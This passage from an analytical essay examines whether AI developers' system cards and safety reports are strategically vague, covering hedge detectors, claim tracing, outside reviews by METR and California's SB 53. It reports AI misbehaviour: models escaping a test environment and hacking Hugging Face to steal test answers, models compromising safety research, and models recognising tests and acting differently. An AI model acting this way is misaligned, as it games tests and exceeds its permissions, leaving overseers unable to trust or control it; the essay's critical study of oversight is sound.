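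The audio result also needs caution. Chen and Zhang attribute it to the way managers respond under pressure, but when they shuffled the audio within each call, destroying the order of the conversation, the score was still 0.83. Most of the signal therefore did not depend on how a manager reacted to a particular question. When they swapped recordings between calls, the score fell to chance, which shows that the signal is specific to each call, but recording quality also varies from call to call. Small companies with weak finance departments may file late more often, hold shorter calls and use worse microphones, and a program could learn to recognise such companies without detecting any evasion.

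### How often an accusation would be right

Suppose we ran a detector on 1,000 hedged sentences, 200 of them strategic and 800 honest, and it classified 80% of each kind correctly. It would flag 160 of the strategic hedges, but it would also flag 160 of the honest ones, so half of the sentences it flagged would be honest.

| Share of hedges that are strategic | Detector right 80% of the time | Right 90% | Right 95% |
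|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

The table gives the share of accusations that would be correct. Critics who think half of all hedges are strategic would find the 80% detector fairly convincing, while people who think only 5% are strategic would dismiss most of what it flagged. The detector cannot settle this disagreement, because interpreting its output requires assuming how common strategic hedges are.

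Text analysis is more reliable for clearing developers of evasion than for accusing them of it. In the example, it would classify 680 sentences as honest and be wrong about 40 of them, or 6%.

An accuracy of 80% is realistic for a harder version of the task. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether language models can spot hidden agendas in chatbots' answers. Strategic vagueness was one of their ten categories. The researchers had instructed the chatbots when to behave this way, so they knew which answers were manipulative. When GPT-4.1 wasn't told which kind of manipulation to look for, it missed 20% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean ones. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer (10%) but missed more (27%). If 20% of answers were manipulative, about 65% of those GPT-5.4 flagged would be manipulative. Both models did better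 when told which kind to look for, as they would be in a check only for vagueness.

Counting flags across a whole document helps a little. If a card had 40 hedges, all honest, the 80% detector would flag about 8 of them on average, and 13 or more only about 4% of the time. If a fifth of the hedges were strategic, it would flag about 13 on average. A high total would therefore be some evidence of strategic hedging, even though nobody could tell which flags were right.

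That calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that the wording clustered by developer. If a company's lawyers favour the phrase "may potentially" and the detector treats it as a sign of evasion, the detector will repeatedly flag that company's honest hedges.

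### Attempts on AI documents

Researchers have begun to apply text analysis to AI documentation, but mostly to answer easier questions than whether a developer is being evasive. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes a program that searches for what developers have published about a model. Three language models then vote on whether each of 23 subjects is covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The biggest gap was in information about deceptive behaviour.

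This measures completeness rather than candour. xAI was among the highest scorers, at about 80%, yet it published its coding model's dishonesty rate without mentioning that the rate exceeded the limit in its own framework. A program that checks for detail would give credit for the rate, but it isn't designed to check for the missing limit.

Chae and colleagues counted safety-related words and found that the documentation for 256 of the 500 models mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. But many safety sections relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone had tested for it, and counting keywords gives these disclaimers as much weight as test results.

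Human experts can notice things that these programs miss. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's experts found that Anthropic had reported several declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". In one outside test, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The experts saw similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's card did include the bad results, so the complaint is about emphasis. A program could look for the same pattern by comparing the tone of each summary with the results beneath it.

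The most informative text analysis so far covers safety frameworks but not system cards. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of what had changed. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of it individually. Where developers had published an account but not a full marked-up comparison, the account failed to identify 64% of the important changes clearly enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. By a more lenient standard, the figure was 30%.

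Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not mention 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu points out that a disorganised developer might also omit changes, because the person writing the summary doesn't know about every edit, but this gives no reason for weakenings to be omitted more often. The difference therefore fits strategic silence better, although staff may find improvements more memorable. Unlike someone who studies hedges, Zhu could check what a developer had left out, because both versions of its framework were public.

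### Adapting the methods to system cards

A detector trained on earnings calls would probably do badly on system cards. When Srivastav and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise manipulation on one topic and tested them on another, the classifiers failed almost completely for several categories because they had learned the vocabulary of the first topic. The leading developers have published only dozens of detailed system cards, far too few to train a new detector from scratch.

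System cards also have no analysts asking questions, but the developer's safety framework could supply some. Software could turn each commitment in the framework into a question, such as "Did the model give novices significant help with biological weapons?", and label the card's answer as direct, partial or missing. This would at least give readers a list of omissions to ask about.

Bushee and his colleagues used analysts' language as a benchmark, and METR's language might serve the same purpose for Anthropic's disclosures. When METR and Anthropic describe the same model, METR's language gives some idea of how much hedging the subject requires. But METR's passages are short, Anthropic can review them before publication, and METR may hedge more because it has seen less than Anthropic has.

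The lack of verified labels is harder to fix, since nobody outside a developer knows which of its past hedges were strategic. Researchers could create labels by giving experienced writers real test results and asking half the writers to describe the results candidly and the other half to make the results look better without lying. A detector that could not tell the two groups' writing apart would be useless on real cards, but even one that succeeded might fail on real cards because a company's lawyers have more practice and time than volunteers in an experiment.

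Developers can also test their text against the detector. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) found that after Loughran and McDonald published their word lists, companies whose filings were often read by software began to avoid the words on the negative list. Language models make such editing almost effortless. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) reworded calls while keeping the figures the same, to test how much wording alone changes a model's predictions. A developer could similarly reword a draft system card until a public detector no longer flagged it, without telling readers anything new about the model. Editing is much less useful against a method like Zhu's, because a developer cannot change the copies of a framework that other people have already saved.

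## Do system cards contain enough evidence to check their claims?

Readers can also set a card's tone aside and trace each claim back to the evidence for it. This takes four questions:

1. What exactly is the developer claiming, and does it define its terms?
2. Which tests bear on the claim, and what were the results?
3. What result would have led to the opposite conclusion?
4. Why do these results support the claim?

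If an answer is missing, anyone with the card can confirm it without guessing at the author's motives.

### Tracing one claim

In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", which covers novel weapons. Under Anthropic's fairly full definition, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new chemical or biological agent without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Four kinds of test are relevant to the claim.

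| Test | Pass mark stated in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts try to plan an attack with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | None | Median of 2 from the biologists; two of three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0 |
| Teams of biologists and AI experts plan a defence against an engineered crop disease in 16 hours | None | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' |
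| Designing RNA sequences | Beat 75% of 57 skilled people; a second mark requires beating the best of them | Passed the first mark |
| Predicting which modified virus shells will assemble | Beat a specialised protein model | Passed |

The crop exercise seems to count against Anthropic's claim. The strongest team of generalists outscored a team with specialists on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

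Anthropic justifies its decision by listing the model's weaknesses. The model rarely produced new ideas and gave optimistic plans until somebody challenged them. It sometimes misreported the conclusions of scientific papers, and some of its yield and dose figures were guesses. These weaknesses are relevant because a team using the model in place of a specialist might have nobody able to catch the mistakes.

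The third question has no clear answer. Anthropic set pass marks only for the two automated tests, and the model passed at least the first mark on both. Because Anthropic considers those tests necessary but not sufficient, the decision depended on the two exercises with no pass mark. The experts' rating scale is a hint, since a 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's and no expert has yet given any model a 4. But Anthropic does not say whether a single 4 would be enough.

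Anthropic also disclosed that most participants used an earlier version of the model without its usual refusals. It suspects that this version has the same weaknesses as the released model, but somewhat worse. The released model may therefore be a better assistant than the one the experts rated. Anthropic wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence.

The claim is partly supported. A reader can see and dispute the evidence and reasoning, but could not have predicted the decision from the results.

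### The GPT-5 card, claim by claim

*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) traced the claims throughout the 60-page system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators, one experienced in AI safety and the other in machine learning, marked every statement about what the system could or could not do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. They then worked out what requirement each claim seemed meant to satisfy. An expert in requirements for safety-critical systems helped settle disagreements.

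They found 74 claims and 22 implied requirements. The claims were spread very unevenly across the requirements. Twenty-nine (39%) concern the requirement about chemical and biological capabilities, while fairness and support for multiple languages have one claim each.

The researchers draw each argument as a diagram, with a conclusion at the top, a strategy beneath it and evidence at the bottom. In the fairness diagram, the conclusion is "GPT-5 is fair", the strategy is to measure the model's biases, and the evidence is its result on a benchmark called BBQ. This argument fails at the first question because OpenAI named the benchmark and gave the scores, but did not define fairness or specify which kinds of unfairness it had in mind.

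A requirement about users' emotional dependence is vague in a different way. OpenAI described research it intended to do, and Khuu and colleagues found nothing in the card that would let a reader check whether the system meets the requirement.

Their diagram for chemical and biological capabilities is much larger and shows an imbalance that is easy to miss in the text. OpenAI discusses the two together, but its case on chemistry consists of one threshold assessment plus the safeguards, while its case on biology has three more strategies. Half the evidence for the requirement is about safeguards.

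The researchers see this as heavy reliance on one kind of protection, but that is partly because of how they worded the requirement. They inferred that GPT-5 should have "little to no" chemical or biological capability. OpenAI was treating the model as High for biological risk as a precaution, so its case for release had to depend on safeguards. They also inferred that GPT-5 should "maximize its self-improvement capabilities", which OpenAI's framework treats as a danger. Researchers have to guess at claims a developer does not state outright, and these two guesses look wrong. The finding that evidence is spread unevenly is more reliable because it depends less on the exact wording of each requirement.

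### The STREAM checklist

A card can contain many claims about a danger and still report each test too thinly for anyone to interpret it. STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, is a checklist for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 items, but some are alternatives, such as those for tests marked by people and those for tests marked by a model, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They fall into six groups:

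- which threat the test is relevant to, and what result would rule the danger in or out;
- how the test's makers wrote and marked the questions;
- which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards and prompts;
- the scores and their margins of error;
- how people did on the same test;
- how the developer got from the scores to its conclusion, and what evidence would have changed it.

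Under STREAM, a developer that omits a detail for security reasons still gets credit for the item if a third party attests to what was left out.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write STREAM, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have followed it. The researchers sent each company their assessment for comment.

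Reed and colleagues found that the three companies' reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 items for some test, and fully met eight. No report met the other seven for any test. The reports met far fewer items for each individual test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind no more than 5 of 19. The table shows the gaps that Reed and colleagues discuss most fully.

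| What was missing | Where | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| A sample question | All three reports | Anthropic's private 33-question test on bioweapons might ask for simple facts or for detailed planning |
| A full account of prompts, tools and computing time | All three | The score might be far below what the model can do |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | All three | Readers cannot tell how close the decision was |
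| Human experts' scores | Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest |
| The effect of using an easier format | o3 | o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%; in the harder format, o3 led by 44% to 35% |

The last two omissions probably have different explanations. The experts' scores were already public when Google DeepMind published its report, and copying them would have revealed nothing to an attacker. Neither ignorance nor security explains why it left them out, although carelessness might. The virology test's makers published their recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have warned that it had used a different one. OpenAI also clearly explained a change of format on another test in the same report.

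OpenAI's failure to say what results would have changed its conclusion is more suspicious than Anthropic's. Under its framework, OpenAI set "indicative thresholds" in advance, so it had at least part of this information and did not publish it. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine them. Reed and his colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only for an example of results that would have signalled a much higher risk, and the developer would be free to revise that example.

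### Do the newest cards give reasons?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman complained that developers reported strong scores and then declared their models safe without explaining how one followed from the other. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Yet o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of its four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as nearly saturated. For one set of three cyber tests, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 had "achieved generally higher performance" than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

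Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, also showed how much a score can depend on the marking. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic had once planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, but later gave it only one. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try would pass 65% of tasks under the ten-try rule:

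1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

One commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that benchmarks don't test the long memory and continuous learning that real work requires. The Active Site trial later gave this view some support by finding that the leading models of mid-2025 did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. OpenAI may therefore have been right about o3, but readers could not have known that from the system card.

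Developers explain their reasons better in the newest cards. In its November card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI separates the biology tests for High from those for Critical and puts the rest under "additional informational assessments".

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) includes excerpts in which OpenAI also explains why it added some new tests. In one, the model has to invent prediction methods in computational biology, because OpenAI thinks scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. Another uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Outsiders can't repeat this test because the data are private, but keeping the data private also keeps the answers out of the model's training data. The small number of results is a bigger weakness. If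 the test marked each prediction right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses for Mythos 5.1 also provides much more than the bare verdicts Stein-Perlman criticised. The newest cards still mostly lack an answer to the third question. In November, Mowshowitz was still asking what higher number would have put Mythos 5.2 over the biology threshold.

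Definitions can also leave gaps in the evidence. As cheema points out, the Mythos 5.2 system card doesn't make clear how common evaluation awareness was. Its 43% figure covers only cases where the model's suspicion of a test affected a choice, so readers can't tell how often the model suspected a test without acting on it.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic traced some of its conclusions to the claims that support them. Its case on misalignment has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, followed by a section on limitations. The "very unlikely" claim about hidden misalignment rests on four sub-claims, two rated "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", so Anthropic states the conclusion more confidently than any of the sub-claims supporting it.

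This can be legitimate if the supports are independent. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20%, "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and the reader starts from even odds. Independent evidence multiplies the odds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 ≈ 0.018, or a probability of about 2%

If all four sub-claims rest on the same evidence, the probability stays at around 20%. They cover different subjects, including experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones, but a model that recognises tests could mislead its developer on more than one of them at once. Setting out the argument this way lets a reader find that weak point.

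### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) separates reproducibility from completeness. Reproducibility requires only the details needed to run a test again, while completeness also covers the test's purpose, marking scheme and known limitations. A developer could publish everything needed to rerun a test without explaining why the result matters. It could also explain the test well but keep the questions private, which may make the test impossible to repeat.

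Simula examined both kinds of problem in its analysis of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Several of the strongest benchmark results depended on Anthropic's internal test software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public version did not offer, so outsiders could not reproduce them. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

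Outsiders would have struggled to check the claims by testing the models themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly, so independent testers could not evaluate it. They could test Fable 5, but when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ran its ten benchmarks, the model's safeguards redirected about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The score therefore partly reflected Opus 4.8's performance, and counting those tasks as failures would have penalized Fable 5 for its safeguards. By the time Simula published its summary, Anthropic had shut down both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to comply with a US export control order.

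Simula's more serious complaint is about declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. The rate at which Mythos 5 compromised safety research had risen sevenfold, and the model and its safeguards had become worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at blocking prompt injection, in which malicious text hijacks a model's instructions. Simula calls this the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence did. However, the sevenfold figure alone doesn't show how serious the decline was, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold.

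Anthropic mentioned the decline on self-harm in the card's executive summary, so the charge that it buried bad news is weaker on that point.

Simula also criticised a background safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without users being told. This was probably one of the safeguards on AI development that Anthropic soon changed. In a changelog dated 11 June, two days after the card came out, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had updated how these safeguards behaved and revised their descriptions throughout the card. An outsider who saved the first version can compare it with the revised one.

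### When a gap suggests a choice

Tracing claims to their evidence shows which ones are supported, but not whether the author was honest or strategic. A strategic author can support every claim in a card and still leave out the test with the worst result, and an honest author in a hurry can forget to include a pass mark.

Some gaps are so common that they reveal little about any one developer. In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues checked 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered architecture, computing needs and performance measures, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias or uses the model was not meant for, and about 20% covered interpretability. Most of the cards were not for frontier models, but they show which subjects authors tend to skip.

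Reports on frontier models describe what evaluators tested more fully than the conditions they worked under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for a little and 2 for full coverage. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. Independent testers wrote some of the reports, and they omitted these details too. Silence about an evaluator's pay is therefore not a sign that a particular developer is hiding something.

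A pattern of gaps can be much stronger evidence of strategic vagueness than a single gap. Suppose a card reports 20 results, ten flattering and ten not, and omits the margin of error for one of the unflattering ones. A careless author who drops one margin at random would do this half the time. If five margins are missing and all five belong to unflattering results, random omission would produce that pattern only about 1.6% of the time, so carelessness is a poor explanation. The gaps could still have an innocent common cause, such as a single inexperienced team running all five tests.

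Differences between topics can form such a pattern. The GPT-5 card's thin case on chemistry stands out because OpenAI made a much fuller one on biology in the same section, so the company knew how to document a danger of this kind. But it may have had fewer chemistry tests to draw on, and nothing in the diagram suggests that the missing evidence was unfavorable. Comparing whole documents is less reliable because their purposes differ. On the scale that Staufer and colleagues used, Google DeepMind's short card for the openly available Gemma 2 scored 0.56 in December 2024, while its long technical paper on Gemini 1.5 scored 1.44.

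Successive cards from one developer are often better for this purpose, because an earlier card shows what the developer knew how to report. In its card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it considered one biology benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that benchmark, without repeating the warning or explaining why it no longer applied. Honest uncertainty is a poor explanation for this omission, because Anthropic had already described the problem itself, though its staff may have changed their minds or overlooked the earlier text.

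Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes test questions and inflates its scores. Anthropic still disclosed more than OpenAI or Google, so a reader who only compared the three companies with each other would have credited Anthropic and missed the change. Zhu found unannounced changes in safety frameworks by comparing versions over time.

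Anthropic handled two changes much better in the Mythos 5.1 card. It had updated its virology test, so it published two earlier models' scores on both versions. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic considers differences of this size unimportant, and readers can use the four scores to judge for themselves. Anthropic also announced that it would drop a test of whether models can evade the screening of DNA orders, because it doubted that a good score meant the designs would work in a laboratory. If a later card omits that test, readers will know that Anthropic gave its reason before it had the next result.

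## Do outside tests, later events and the law reveal what a developer knew?

A developer decides what goes into its system card but has less control over outside tests, accidents and legal records. These are a useful check, though they don't all check the same thing. It helps to ask separately whether the danger is real, whether the developer had evidence of the danger when it published, and whether it misstated that evidence. The answers can differ because a developer may see no warning before its model does serious harm, or may misreport a test of a safe model.

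| Source of evidence | Is the danger real? | Did the developer have evidence? | Did it misstate the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test of the model | Often shows this | No | No |
| Reviewer who sees internal results | Sometimes | Yes, for whatever the developer shares | Yes, for the same material |
| Later incident | Yes, for that kind of event | Only if records show when the first warning came | Rarely |
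| Employee who speaks up | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Court or regulator that can demand records | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

### Who gets to look inside

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested several frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 OpenAI said it had given the UK's AI Security Institute versions of its models with some protections removed, along with non-public details of its safeguards. Testers with this access can find weaknesses that a customer would miss. But unless the developer tells them, they don't learn what its own staff had found.

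Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts behind such access are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of results. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, and in January 2026 they judged that the best current practice reached only the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. A clean report from an outside tester therefore means, at most, that the tester found nothing misleading in what it saw.

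METR obtained unusually wide access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but METR says they had no editorial control.

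A company could abuse this arrangement by blocking the most damaging fact. METR partly addressed this by stating that, beyond what the report noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but an evaluator with no product to launch has told them whether it matters to those conclusions.

### How outside review works at Anthropic

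Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, sets out a procedure for reviewing the company's Risk Reports. An outside reviewer, who must have no financial interest in the company, receives the report within a week of when the directors do and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer assesses the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions in the public version. The reviewer may not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

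This full review is compulsory only if the model has passed the threshold for automating AI research and the report on it is significantly redacted. The company's own leaders or trustees judge whether the redactions are significant. If those terms still applied in November, Anthropic's disputed decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold also meant that the full review was not compulsory.

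Anthropic changed the policy on 29 April so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz said the Trust had not requested one for the August Risk Report, and he thought it should next time.

The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) listed reasons for removing text from published reports but did not promise to mark the gaps. In the July version, Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason, much as IAS 37 requires of companies that withhold details of a lawsuit. But in April it promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, while in July it promised it to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted copy for the rest. Anthropic may have been worried about leaks, but fewer people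 can now compare what the company knew with what it published.

### What METR found in one report

METR (2026) reviewed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In the review, published on 8 May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

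Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

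Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other eleven, to clarify their answers. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and called Anthropic's sentence "not accurate". Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different".

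Anthropic had already disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, so readers could have learned that some staff initially disagreed. Only someone with inside information could have found the missing answer. METR also noticed that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which made the survey look slightly more reassuring than it was. If careless errors are equally likely to help or hurt the company, two errors will both help it a quarter of the time, so these two are weak evidence of bias. METR did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately misleading anyone.

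METR based its view of the risk mainly on other evidence. This included its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the danger, even though it overstated its evidence. METR shared its list of objections in March and its finished review in April. It also wrote an updated version that dropped two objections because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

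Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it removed nothing. A veto could hide a bad review completely, but Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed redactions directly. Anthropic showed METR all five passages it had removed from its report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had withheld four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. But METR concluded that publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. The redactions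 were therefore mostly justified.

METR also learned privately that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at secretly carrying out a suspicious side task than Anthropic had reported. The published result therefore probably overstated the danger, while a company hiding bad news would want to understate it. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes.

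### The July 2026 incident

Sometimes an accident tests a developer's statements before any reviewer does. In July 2026, two OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*

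OpenAI had earlier written that the GPT-5.6 models "do not reach" its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. As Nolan describes it, a model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI says in its framework that it will "halt further development" of a model at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

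Several critics thought the July models qualified as Critical. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the policy suggested they did, because the models had worked alone over a weekend, trying different attacks and combining several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed the classification. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

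Johnson also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI could also have argued that one victim is not "many" systems, or that Hugging Face was not defended well enough to count. The wording allows all of these arguments, which is a problem in a rule meant to stop development.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a thorough review with outside advisers, followed by a public technical report. OpenAI could reasonably wait for a full investigation before making a final classification. But its staff already knew what the models had done, so the company could have said which part of the definition was in doubt.

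Neither the incident nor OpenAI's September decision that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical proves that the earlier statement about GPT-5.6 was false. Nolan does not say how much each model contributed to the break-in, and the unreleased model may have done the hardest part. The incident is also poor evidence about OpenAI's February claim that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, because GPT-5.3-Codex is a different, older model.

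Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts a few days after OpenAI did. If OpenAI's staff had noticed the early breakouts, the company had relevant evidence well before July. Anthropic and Meta may have searched their logs only after OpenAI's disclosure, or they may have known already and waited for another company to disclose first. The date each company first recorded a breakout would settle this, but news reports of the incident seldom include it.

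### Why an accident shows error more readily than concealment

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment once in every 1,000 runs. A developer that watches 300 runs before publishing will see no breakout 74% of the time, and can honestly say so. If its staff then run the model 10,000 times, at least one breakout is almost certain:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74, and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

A later incident is almost certain whether or not the developer had seen a breakout and hidden it, so the incident barely changes the odds that the developer concealed something. It only shows that a statement such as "the model does not break out" was wrong.

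Investigators can learn more by recreating the conditions and measuring how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaves in one run in ten, 300 realistic tests would almost certainly have revealed the problem, so the developer either saw it or ran poor tests. This inference is weaker if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

Readers are also bad at imagining what a developer knew before an accident. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical episodes and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it to have been more predictable, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. After the Hugging Face break-in, earlier hints of autonomy in OpenAI's system cards look like warnings. To judge them fairly, a reader would have to count similar hints about models that never caused trouble.

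### What California's law says

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives the state some power over what developers say. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. KPMG estimates in *State AI Safety Laws* that only a few companies currently qualify.

California's SB 53 forbids a developer from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The ban also covers statements about how the developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,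 or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the ban does not cover misleading statements about smaller dangers.

Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This preserves evidence of what a developer knew when it published, but only evidence that was cut from a published document. This rule doesn't require a developer to keep a test result that never reached a draft.

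According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also summarize for the office any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The California Legislature exempted these incident reports, assessments and whistleblower reports from public records requests, so state officials can compare them with what a developer has published but other readers cannot.

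Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption during drafting.

### Employees who know the answer

An employee who helped run a test may know both the result and why the company described it vaguely. SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" when they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

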